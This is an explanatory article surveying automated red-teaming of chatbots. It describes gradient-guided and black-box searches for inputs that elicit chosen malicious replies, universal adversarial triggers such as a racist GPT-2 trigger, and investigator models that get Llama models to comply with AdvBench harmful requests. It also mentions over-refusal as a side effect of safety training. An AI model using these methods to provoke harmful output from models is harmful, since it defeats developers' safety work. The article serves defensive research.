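# Training chatbots on the offensive replies that automated red-teaming finds

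## Why chatbots give offensive replies, and how the repair loop works

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Current chatbots are neural networks trained on very large collections of human writing, and they sometimes produce insults, threats or bigotry that their developers never wanted. Automated red-teaming uses a program or a model, instead of people, to find inputs that provoke such replies. Developers can then train the chatbot to stop giving the replies that the search found, attack it again, and repeat. How much this can fix depends partly on why chatbots give offensive replies, and much of the reason is their ordinary training.

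### How a chatbot learns to reply

A chatbot reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its neural network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The network uses the user's message and the reply so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so every probability is positive and together they add up to one. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) ran an early search for malicious replies on small networks with vocabularies of 10,000 to 30,000 whole words and embeddings of 300 numbers.

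In a simplified example, a user writes "my laptop will not start" and the training reply is "try another charger". Only three tokens can open the reply, and the network gives "try" a logit of 3, "have" a logit of 2 and "stop" a logit of 0. The softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make the replies in the training data more probable. The loss to minimize is the negative log-likelihood of the reference reply y, given the message x:

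L(x, y) = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

Here y_t is the token at position t of the reply. If the network gives the example's four tokens (three words and an end-of-reply marker) probabilities of 0.705, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is 0.35 + 1.61 + 2.30 + 0.69 = 4.95. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, across the whole collection of dialogues.

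Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. In the example, the average is 1.24 and the perplexity is about 3.5, as if the network were choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. Real conversation is much harder to predict. One of He and Glass's models, trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, had a perplexity of 52 on chats outside its training data.

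The program then picks each token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, which makes conversation more varied. With the numbers above, greedy decoding opens every reply with "try", while sampling opens about one reply in 28 with "stop".

Attackers can also use gradients. An attacker who has the model's weights (white-box access) can compute how the probability of a chosen reply would change with each word of the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read the replies.

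### Why a malicious sentence keeps some probability

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible sentence keeps some chance of being generated. More importantly, the loss takes no account of whether a wrong token is harmless or offensive. Its slope with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the reference token and p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. In the laptop example, training pushes "have" down about seven times as hard as "stop" because "have" is about seven times as likely, even though "have" would probably begin a helpful question and "stop" might begin "stop whining".

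He and Glass describe the cause similarly, saying that training teaches a model "what to say" but never "what not to say". In their clearest example, the Ubuntu model gave a high probability to a threat to kill the user. "Kill" is a common word in Ubuntu support, where it means to stop a process, and "kill you" appeared in the training chats as a joke. The model generalized from such uses without the context that shows a speaker is not serious. He and Glass wrote a list of malicious replies and searched for inputs that would make the model likely to produce them. Of the Ubuntu replies that passed their stricter test of probability, more than 70 percent appeared nowhere in the training data, even inside a longer sentence, so removing malicious sentences from the data would not have prevented most of these cases.

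The choice of decoding method strongly affected what these models wrote. He and Glass tested 1,000 target sentences on the Ubuntu chats and on a set of recorded telephone conversations, both friendly in tone. Their search found no input that produced any of the targets under greedy decoding. They then tried a looser test, in which the target's words had to be, on average, at least as probable as the words of real replies, and the input had to look like something a user might type. This time the search succeeded for about 49 percent of the targets on the Ubuntu data and about 19 percent on the telephone data. Greedy decoding keeps these sentences from appearing because it produces a malicious word only if that word is more probable than every alternative at its position. However, greedy replies also tend to be dull, repeating a few stock phrases.

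A sentence that meets the criterion can still be rare. "Shut up" is three tokens, counting the end marker. At the Ubuntu model's average word probability of roughly one in 52, sampling would produce exactly that reply about once in 140,000 tries. The concern is the combined probability of many such sentences in a service that answers many messages.

Larger chatbots learn from much less friendly data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, studied BST 2.7B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights that Facebook AI Research had trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit and then on smaller sets of polite conversation written by paid crowdworkers. The polite data helped in ordinary chat. An automatic classifier flagged 8.1 percent of the Reddit-only version's replies to everyday openings, compared with 1.8 percent of BST 2.7B's. The polite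 data did not help when people had written the dialogues to provoke bad replies. Human judges found 57.2 percent of the Reddit-only model's replies acceptable, and 55 percent of BST 2.7B's. BST 2.7B used beam search, which keeps several high-probability partial replies and returns one of the best, instead of sampling. The protection that He and Glass saw in greedy decoding therefore did not extend to cautious decoding in general.

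### The four steps of the loop

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had already shown the gap between ordinary use and attack in public. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and sexual messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that the developers had built in filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. They had also been encouraged by the experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot with some 40 million users in China. Lee blamed a coordinated attack and conceded "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not explain what the vulnerability was. Many of the worst tweets came from users who simply told Tay to repeat their words. Tay also adapted to what people wrote to it, which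 a chatbot with fixed weights does not do, so its failure had a different mechanism from the one He and Glass studied. But in both cases, the harmful replies came from inputs that no one had tried before release.

The repair loop is a routine for trying such inputs first. It has four steps: search, judge, correct and test again.

The search step produces inputs and records the tested chatbot's reply to each. The inputs may come from people, an optimization program, or an attacker model, which is a language model that writes them. The next step receives the input-reply pairs, most of which are usually harmless.

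The judge then separates the offensive replies from the rest. It can be a person, a list of banned words, or an offensiveness classifier, which is a model that scores whether a reply is offensive, ideally taking the preceding dialogue into account. When the search works from a list of target sentences, whoever wrote the list has already done the judging. The correction step leaves out any offensive replies the judge missed and trains the chatbot to avoid harmless ones that were flagged by mistake.

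Correction uses the bad pairs to change the chatbot's weights. The two main families of methods are negative training, which lowers the probability of the bad reply to the input that elicited it, and safe-response substitution, which trains the chatbot to give a harmless reply instead. If the chatbot had answered the laptop owner with "stop whining", negative training would make that reply less likely, while substitution might teach the chatbot to say "sorry to hear that".

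After retraining, developers attack the updated chatbot again. Replaying the old inputs shows only whether the chatbot has learned its corrections, while attacks kept out of training show whether the repair generalizes. Developers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or, in some studies, of attacked cases) that produce a bad reply. The successful attempts then become new material for the correction step. Developers also have to test ordinary conversation because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a chatbot that says "I don't know how to respond" at every turn is inoffensive but far from engaging.

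### Loops with people as the attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran a loop of this kind with crowdworkers doing the search. They attacked and repaired an offensiveness classifier rather than a chatbot. The researchers first trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. A message counted as safe if it would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". After collecting 1,000 messages that beat the classifier, the researchers retrained it on these and the earlier data, then started the next round. They ran three rounds, and from the second onward a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

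The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five to 2.56 and then to 1.6. The requirement to fool two classifiers at once explains little of the fall, because fewer than 1 percent of messages fooled the newer one but not the original. Workers also used fewer obscenities. These appeared in 18.2 percent of a control collection of 3,000 offensive messages written with no classifier to beat, but in 2.6 percent of messages in the first round of attacks and 1.2 percent in the third. Workers turned instead to negation, figures of speech and remarks that only make sense with some knowledge of the world.

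Dinan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that get flagged). On test messages from all three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks reached an F1 of 67.6, and the one trained on the control messages reached 41.8. Some of that difference arose because the first classifier's training and test messages came from the same rounds. On the Wikipedia comments, three rounds of repair raised recall from 81.5 to 86.1 percent but cut precision from 85.3 to 71.4 percent, so the repaired classifier flagged more harmless comments. Chatbots can develop a similar fault, called over-refusal, in which safety training leads them to refuse or deflect harmless requests.

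In a further collection, workers could continue an existing conversation, and their average score went back up to 2.89 even though they faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. Context gave them new ways to offend. In one exchange, a speaker mentions a love of reading, and the other replies, without using a rude word, that reading the menu does not count. After retraining on 24,000 examples in context, 2,400 of them offensive, the best classifier could see the preceding dialogue and scored an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for a similar classifier that could not.

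Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations, each with one of several chatbots, and told them to talk naturally while goading the chatbot into an unsafe reply. At each turn the worker marked the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, estimated how much of the population would agree: almost nobody, under 10 percent, under half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset has 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 utterances from workers and chatbots. About 40 percent of the utterances were labeled offensive, and roughly a third of those came from the chatbots. The same team published a separate paper on the dataset the following year, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

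The labels are useful but noisy. In a separate task, annotators sorted utterances into hate speech, personal attacks, profanity and other offensiveness. Their agreement on whether an utterance was offensive or safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States.

BAD also shows how people learn to attack chatbots. Many workers began with swearing, which existing classifiers catch easily. When the researchers changed the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and got more offensive replies. Workers succeeded more often as a conversation went on and they found the chatbot's weak points, and they also improved with each further conversation. Overall, the chatbots still replied offensively more often to offensive messages (about a third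 of the time) than to safe ones (12.9 percent).

### Why researchers automated the search

Skilled manual testing is expensive, and each repair makes some of that work out of date, because attacks that worked on the old weights may reveal little about the new ones. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the testing because writing tests by hand is expensive and limits their number and variety. They cited Tay as an example of the kind of oversight they hoped to make rarer. The chatbots in BAD gave about 9,000 offensive replies over the whole collection. In their first and simplest experiment, Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions for a much larger chatbot, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies as offensive. No person wrote any of those questions, but people still had a part in the judging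 because the classifier had learned from BAD. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing and warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure.

Four years earlier, He and Glass had a different motive. They wanted to know whether any input could make a well-trained model give a malicious reply. If human testers find no such input, one may still exist. Their inputs were at most 15 words long, and the Ubuntu experiments used a vocabulary of 30,000 words, which allows about 10^67 word sequences. Even a program cannot try them all, so it needs a way to decide which words to change.

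## Searching for an input that produces a chosen malicious reply

He and Glass made the search manageable by choosing the replies first. They wrote 200 malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and "i order you", and expanded the list to 1,000 by adding openings like "oh", "well" and "i think". For each of these target sentences, the program looks for a trigger input, a message that makes the chatbot produce the target or at least give it a high probability. Because the targets are already known to be malicious, the program only has to measure how probable an input makes the target.

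The chatbots were recurrent networks, which read a message one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. A second network then writes the reply. In the simpler design, this second network works mainly from the final hidden state. The other design adds an attention mechanism, which lets the second network use the hidden states from every position in the message.

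### What the search minimizes

For a message x of n words and a target y of m tokens, the search minimizes

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) + λR(x)

The first term is the training loss from the previous section, averaged over the target's tokens. Unlike training, the search changes the message and keeps the weights fixed.

R(x) keeps the message natural. It is the average negative log-likelihood of the message's words under a separate language model, which He and Glass trained on the same conversations:

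R(x) = −(1/n) Σ_t log P_LM(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

A jumble of unrelated words has a high R, and an ordinary sentence has a low one. λ was 1 in searches for messages that a user might type, and 0 in searches where any string of words would do. The program ignores R while the message is natural enough. It also shrinks the term for any target word that is already probable enough, so that the search concentrates on the others.

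### Why adjusting the numbers directly failed

He and Glass first tried to optimize the message the way training optimizes weights, by adjusting the embeddings of the input words step by step to make the target reply more probable. On the Ubuntu chatbot with attention, they found inputs that produced 7.2 percent of the malicious targets under greedy decoding. The same procedure found inputs for 95 percent of 500 ordinary replies that the chatbot had actually given. But an embedding adjusted this way usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so nobody could type the message.

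They also tried a version that stayed closer to real words. A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for all the others. They let the entries take any value between 0 and 1, and added a penalty that pushed each vector toward a single large entry. This search found inputs that produced 1.7 percent of the malicious target replies and 63.4 percent of the ordinary ones. When they replaced each vector with the real word that had the largest entry, both rates fell to zero. The replacement changed each vector only slightly, but the differences built up as the network processed the message. One input that had produced "no support for you" produced the harmless "i think you can set" after the replacement.

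### Gibbs-enum, one word at a time

Their next algorithm, gibbs-enum, uses only real words at every step. Its name comes from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that updates one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with a 15-word message. If the message has to be natural, the language model writes it. Otherwise the program picks the words at random.
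2. At the first position, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the word's one-hot vector. This gives a rough estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, of how much substituting that word would lower the loss.
3. It shortlists the 100 most promising words, runs the chatbot once with each in place (a forward pass), and computes the true loss. It keeps the best one if it improves on the current word.
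4. It moves to the next position and does the same. One trip through all 15 positions is a sweep. The program makes up to 50 sweeps, and stops early if a whole sweep brings no improvement.
5. It repeats the search from ten different starting messages and keeps the best result.

The estimates in the second step can be wrong because they assume the loss changes in a straight line between one word and another, so the program tests the shortlisted words. With the shortlist, a sweep takes 15 gradient computations and 1,500 test runs of the chatbot, while trying every word in the 30,000-word Ubuntu vocabulary would take 450,000 runs.

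Gibbs-enum can get stuck at a message that changing any single word won't improve, even if changing two words together would. To measure how often it misses, He and Glass ran it on the ordinary Ubuntu replies, for which a trigger input certainly exists. The search found one for 65 percent of the replies from the simpler chatbot and 82.8 percent of those from the chatbot with attention. A failed search therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a trigger input is rare or absent.

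The only way to be certain that no input produces a given reply is to try every input. He and Glass did this on a toy problem, training networks to read one word and spell the next. Inputs were up to six characters long, drawn from an alphabet of 33. None of the 33^6 inputs, about 1.3 billion, produced any of 500 malicious strings under greedy decoding. The task is much simpler than conversation, but the experiment led them to look at sampling as well as greedy decoding.

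### What counts as a hit

The hit rate is the share of target sentences for which the search finds a trigger input that meets a stated criterion. He and Glass used three criteria for the reply:

- **Greedy hit:** the chatbot produces exactly the target sentence under greedy decoding.
- **Sample-avg hit:** the average log-probability of the target's words is above a threshold.
- **Sample-min hit:** every word of the target is above that threshold.

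The threshold is the chatbot's average log-probability per word on real replies in conversations kept out of training. For the simpler Ubuntu chatbot it is −3.95, or a probability of about one in 52 per word.

Suppose the target is "you are a pest" and some message gives its words probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.002, with 0.5 for the end marker. The average log-probability is −2.19, well above −3.95, so this is a sample-avg hit. It is not a sample-min hit, because "pest" has a probability of only 0.002. He and Glass added the stricter criterion because common words can raise a sentence's average above the threshold even when its offensive part is very unlikely. When they plotted the probabilities word by word, the uncommon, offensive words tended to be the ones with too low a probability.

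The "io" versions of the two sampling criteria also require the input's average log-probability per word under the language model to exceed that model's average on real sentences. For Ubuntu, that average was −4.12, or a probability of about one in 62 per word. Without this condition, the search usually found ungrammatical strings.

### Hit rates on three kinds of conversation

The Ubuntu and Switchboard (telephone) conversations were friendly. He and Glass also trained chatbots on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles with many insults and threats. The table gives the percentage of malicious targets hit. "Plausible" marks the io versions.

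| Chatbot | Greedy | Sample-min | Sample-min, plausible | Sample-avg | Sample-avg, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, simpler | 0 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 53.9 | 48.6 |
| Ubuntu, attention | 0 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| Switchboard, simpler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| Switchboard, attention | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| OpenSubtitles, simpler | 3 | 29.4 | 8.8 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| OpenSubtitles, attention | 6.6 | 29.4 | 9.8 | 73.5 | 60.8 |

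Only the subtitle chatbots gave malicious replies under greedy decoding, and the inputs that caused them were jumbles of unconnected words. Requiring a plausible input barely changed the results of the average test on the friendly data, but it cut the sample-min rates on the subtitles by about two thirds. Many of the subtitle chatbots' most probable malicious replies therefore depended on inputs that people would be unlikely to type.

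He and Glass suggest that the Ubuntu chatbots were easier to manipulate by changing the message than the Switchboard ones because their replies depended more on it. The perplexities fit this explanation. On Ubuntu, the simpler chatbot, which sees the previous message, had a perplexity of 52, compared with 62 for a language model that doesn't see it. On Switchboard, the corresponding figures were much closer, at 40 and 42.

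He and Glass also made a list of 500 random sequences of common words, and the search found no input that produced any of them, on any chatbot or by any criterion. The chatbots had learned to avoid ungrammatical replies, but the search could still find inputs that produced grammatical insults.

### What a hit leaves open

A hit shows that at least one input makes a malicious reply about as probable, per word, as a real one. Such a reply can still be very rare, as the "shut up" example in the previous section showed. The input can be very rare too, since a 15-word message that just meets the plausibility condition has a probability of roughly one in 10^27 under the language model. Other messages may have a similar effect, but the hit rate counts targets with at least one trigger input and does not estimate how many trigger inputs users would send.

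The 1,000 entries on the list come from 200 original sentences. "I do not like you", "well i do not like you" and "oh i do not like you" count as separate targets, so one weakness in the chatbot can produce several hits. The percentages therefore describe this list better than they describe malicious replies in general.

The threshold does not mark a sharp boundary, however. When He and Glass halved the required probability per word for both the reply and the input, the plausible sample-avg rate rose to about 73 percent on Ubuntu and 39 to 41 percent on Switchboard. Even at the lower limit, a five-token malicious reply would be only 2^5, or 32, times less likely than an ordinary reply of the same length at the original threshold. Each hit matters for repair because it supplies a specific input-reply pair that developers can use for negative training.

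### Searching without access to the weights

Gibbs-enum needs the chatbot's weights to compute its gradients. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, treated the chatbot as a black box and replaced the gradients with trial and error. They trained a second network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, to take a desired reply and write a message that would produce it. The chatbot they tested was a recurrent network trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges.

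The generator learned in two stages. Liu and colleagues sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot, recorded its replies, and trained the generator to predict each post from the reply. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the generator tries out messages and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward was the similarity between the chatbot's reply O and the target O*:

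R = cos(ē_O, ē_O*)

Here ē is the average of the embeddings of a sentence's words, and the cosine measures how closely two such averages point in the same direction. Identical sentences score 1. At test time, the generator produced 50 or 200 messages for each target, and the attack kept the one whose reply scored highest. An attacker therefore needs at most 200 queries for a new target, but training the generator takes at least 160,000 additional queries.

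The method succeeded on roughly 80 to 100 percent of targets when success meant a similarity above 0.5, but that is a weak standard. For targets of seven to ten words taken from real Twitter conversations, the messages that originally came before them already produced replies with an average similarity of 0.566. The generator raised this to 0.709 with 50 candidates and 0.726 with 200. Averaging embeddings also discards word order and can hide a contradiction. For the target "i'm just trying to be a good person", the chatbot's reply that it was not, and was just trying to be a better person, scored 0.952.

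*Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate message-writing network for each target instead of one network for all of them. Each network starts as a language model trained on Twitter, which helps keep its messages fluent, and writes one word at a time. To judge a partly written message, the program completes it five times, sends the results to the chatbot and averages the rewards. It also retrains the network on the best messages found so far. When the target is a whole reply, the reward is again how similar the chatbot's reply is to it.

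A second task asked only that the reply contain a chosen word w. Its reward was based on

R = max_t [p_t(w) − max_(v≠w) p_t(v)]

where p_t is the chatbot's probability for a word at position t of the reply. R is positive when w is the most probable word at some position. Computing it requires the chatbot's output probabilities, which someone who can only read the replies does not have.

The program succeeded for 65 percent of 200 common words and 30 percent of 50 malicious or dirty words. For the malicious words, Liu and colleagues used ten messages per round instead of five and allowed 100 rounds instead of 50, which permitted up to 25,000 queries per word instead of 6,250. Successful searches for malicious words took about 39 rounds on average, or up to roughly 9,700 queries. A reply can contain a forbidden word without being malicious, as with "kill" in the Ubuntu chats.

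On whole replies, the separate networks did slightly better than the shared generator. For the real seven-to-ten-word targets, their average similarity was 0.748, compared with 0.726, but they used up to 12,500 queries per target instead of 200. In both studies, the targets for this task were ordinary Twitter sentences and replies that the chatbot had already given, not a list of malicious sentences. Both methods did better on the chatbot's own replies. These results show that black-box search can steer a chatbot toward a chosen sentence, but they include no hit rate for whole malicious replies to compare with He and Glass's.

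### Searching for the reply and the input together

All these searches need someone to write the bad reply in advance. They don't test insults that the list's author did not think of, and a search for one exact wording can fail even when the chatbot would readily give a close paraphrase. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* by letting the program change the reply as well as the input. They worked with GPT-2 (762 million weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights), which continue a text instead of answering a message.

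Their algorithm, ARCA, maximizes

φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

where x is the input and o is the output. The function φ scores how well the pair matches a description, such as a harmless input followed by a toxic output. The second term pulls the search toward outputs that the model would really produce. If P(o | x) is above one half, greedy decoding must produce o, because each of its tokens then has a probability above one half too. In practice, greedy decoding often produced o at much lower probabilities.

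Like gibbs-enum, ARCA changes one token at a time and tests a shortlist exactly, but it works through the tokens of both the input and the output. A new output token must be likely given the text before it, and it must keep the text after it likely. The gradient at that token reflects only the second condition, so it gives no information for the last output token. For the first condition, ARCA gets the exact probability of every possible token at that position from a single run of the model.

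Jones and colleagues first tested ARCA with fixed targets, using 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens from online news discussions. The input could not share any token with the target, which ruled out asking the model to repeat it. On three-token targets, every method they tried failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those targets may be impossible to produce under greedy decoding, so they also calculated the success rate over only the targets that at least one search had found an input for. By that measure, ARCA succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-2, compared with 29 percent for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that shortlists tokens in a similar way.

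The difference between ARCA and AutoPrompt was much larger when the output was not fixed in advance. An input-output pair counted as a success if every input token had a toxicity score below 0.01, at least one output token scored above 0.5, and greedy decoding produced the output from the input. ARCA found such pairs reliably at every length tested, while AutoPrompt never found one. ARCA's finds included insults about named celebrities that no one had specified as target outputs.

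The open search relies on φ instead of the list to identify offensive text, and the program exploits any errors in φ. When Jones and colleagues used a neural toxicity classifier for φ, the search returned text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. They settled for summing the toxicity scores of individual tokens, which is harder to fool but misses insults made of innocent words. Many of the inputs were also gibberish until they added a term for naturalness and, in some runs, held the opening words fixed.

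ARCA needs the model's weights, but some of the inputs it found also worked on a model it had never searched. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token inputs that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and gave them to the larger GPT-3, which produced toxic text for 20 of them.

### From one target to a described behavior

Later work again trained a generator, using much larger models. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected responses from a language model and trained an "investigator" model to recover the prompts, much as the Reverse Dialogue Generator had done. They then trained it to prefer prompts that made a target response more probable. The investigator tended to tell the model to repeat the target, as users had done with Tay. Li and colleagues therefore ran further rounds that penalized prompts favored in earlier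 ones, which led the investigator to other strategies, such as opening with a topic heading that leads into the target.

They also replaced the target sentence with a rubric, a description of the wanted behavior that another language model uses to check replies. Their investigators succeeded on every case in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, against Llama-3.1 8B, and on 98 percent against a Llama model with 70 billion weights. AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it insults the user, but the same kind of search can use a rubric for either failure.

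*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) also gives a clearer justification for the naturalness term. It argues that searching for the input that makes a reply most probable is badly posed, because far more meaningless strings than sensible sentences can make that reply probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an input x given a reply y is proportional to P(y | x) P(x). Taking negative logarithms gives −log P(y | x) − log P(x), which is nearly the loss that gibbs-enum minimizes with λ set to 1, except that gibbs-enum averages each term over its length.

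In tests on 371 question-answer pairs, a gradient-guided search that started from random words produced questions much less natural than real ones, even with log P(x) added. Nando Tezoh and colleagues got the most natural questions by starting from one written by a reverse model, making random edits, and accepting or rejecting them according to both terms. These questions made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did. The plausible searches by He and Glass had also started from text written by a language model.

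Reverse models still work without access to the weights. *PTP* (2026) trains one on a black-box model's own responses and accepts any prompt that leads to a response close enough to the original. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) extends the search from single messages to whole conversations. *AuditBench* (2026) uses a language model with a set of tools to investigate another model for hidden behaviors. Some of these tools only send prompts and collect the responses, while others read or alter the target model's internal activity.

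## Trigger phrases that work on many inputs

The searches described so far look for a separate message for each malicious reply. A universal trigger is a short token sequence that elicits bad output when attached to many different inputs. The idea comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding one barely visible pattern to almost any photograph made a network misclassify it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*.

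Once someone has found a universal trigger, anyone can paste it in front of a message, without needing the model's weights or any further search. Developers can also learn from the trigger because it works whatever text follows, which shows a general pattern in the model's behavior, while an ordinary trigger input may depend on a quirk of one sentence.

### One phrase and a set of bad outputs

To attack a classifier, Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger t that minimizes

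E_x [L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

Here x is an input from a dataset, and "t; x" is the trigger t followed by that input. The classifier is f, and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. E_x is the average over the inputs. Averaging makes the trigger universal, because a phrase that works on only one input scores badly.

A language model needs a looser goal. It usually writes a continuation that fits the text before it, so no trigger could make it produce one fixed sentence after every input. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a set of toxic texts with similar content. In the notation of the previous sections, the search minimizes

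L(t) = −E_(x,y) Σ_i log P(y_i | t, x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

where y is one of the toxic texts. Their own formula has log(1 − p) in place of −log p, where p is the probability of a target token. Both expressions fall as p rises, but −log p falls much faster when p is small.

Because nobody can list every possible input and every toxic text, Wallace and colleagues began with racist tweets as the targets and non-racist tweets as the inputs. They then found that thirty racist statements of their own, with no inputs, gave similar results. This made the search simpler, but it removed the average over inputs, so the search no longer rewards a trigger for working in front of other text.

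### How the search picks a token

For a language model, the search starts with a meaningless trigger, the token "a" repeated six times, and improves one position at a time. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over a batch of examples. For a small move from e to e', calculus gives

L(e') ≈ L(e) + (e' − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Swapping e for e' should therefore change the loss by about (e' − e) · g, and the token with the most negative value is the most promising. Since e · g is the same for every candidate, the program can rank the whole vocabulary by computing e' · g once per token. For the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, this took less computation than one forward pass.

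Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Moving to the candidate (0, 1) is a step of (−1, 1), so the predicted change in loss is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. Suppose also that the true loss curves upward in the second direction, so that the true change is the predicted change plus the square of the step's second entry.

| Candidate | Step from (1, 0) | Predicted change | True change |
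|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | +1 | +2 |

The gradient ranks (0, 1) first, but (−1, 0) actually lowers the loss twice as much. The gradient's estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is rarely a small change. The program therefore computes the true losses of the top candidates with forward passes, as gibbs-enum does, which can change their ranking.

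Wallace and colleagues also added a beam search over partly revised triggers instead of partial replies. This helps when a token is only useful in combination with a later one. Keeping five versions considerably improved their attacks on question-answering models but made little difference for classifiers. For GPT-2, they tested 100 candidates per position and kept only the best version.

Because some tokens are only pieces of words, the trigger's text after a swap may divide into different tokens when a user types it. The program therefore converted the trigger back to text and tokenized it again after each swap, although this rarely affected the search with such short triggers.

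Wallace and colleagues also repeated their searches from several starting points and reached similar losses each time. They concluded that a model has multiple effective triggers, so training a chatbot to resist one may leave others effective.

### What the triggers did

The published six-token trigger for the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million weights) consists of word fragments run together in mixed capitals, followed by an ordinary word that names a racial group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations, drawing each token from the ten most probable (top-k sampling with k = 10), and labeled them by hand. They found an explicitly racist statement in 63 percent and judged only 2 percent to be neither racial nor offensive. Their full breakdown adds up to 110 percent, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

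The group's name alone did not cause the racist output. When the name was the only input, 2 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist. Triggers that named another group instead could also produce egregious text.

These counts come from giving the model the trigger alone, with no user text after it. Wallace and colleagues also show the model continuing harmless text with racist text when the trigger comes first, but they give only individual samples, not a rate. Their evidence that one trigger works on many inputs is much stronger for classifiers. On a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, even though they had banned opinion words from the trigger. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46 percent, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13 percent.

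Some triggers worked because of patterns in the training data. One classifier judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. For pairs in which the second sentence did follow, adding one common word to that sentence made the classifier label 99.43 percent of them contradictions. That word was more strongly associated with the label "contradiction" than any other word in the training data, and the classifier had evidently learned the association as a shortcut.

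The GPT-2 trigger is harder to explain. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) tested variations of it. Written out, the trigger has four words, which can go in 24 orders. Only six orders produced coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the group's name. When the researchers replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five of the words led to problematic text. The effect therefore seems to need both the fragments and a suitable last word.

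Subhash and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 continues the trigger as it would racist text because it represents the two similarly. In the model's final layer, the trigger lay closer to racist sentences than to sentences on other subjects. They compared the representations after reducing them to fewer dimensions, which they warn may give an incomplete picture.

The researchers repeated the comparison with triggers designed to produce claims that the Earth is flat or that vaccines are harmful. These triggers lay close to sentences on both sides of each argument, and some of the text they produced defended vaccines or a round Earth. At least for these two subjects, the triggers controlled the topic more reliably than the opinion.

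### Triggers that fit a conversation

A developer can easily detect a string like the GPT-2 trigger because a language model gives it a very low probability. Such a string would also be useless against a voice assistant, which receives ordinary words from speech recognition. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) looked for attacks that would pass as conversation.

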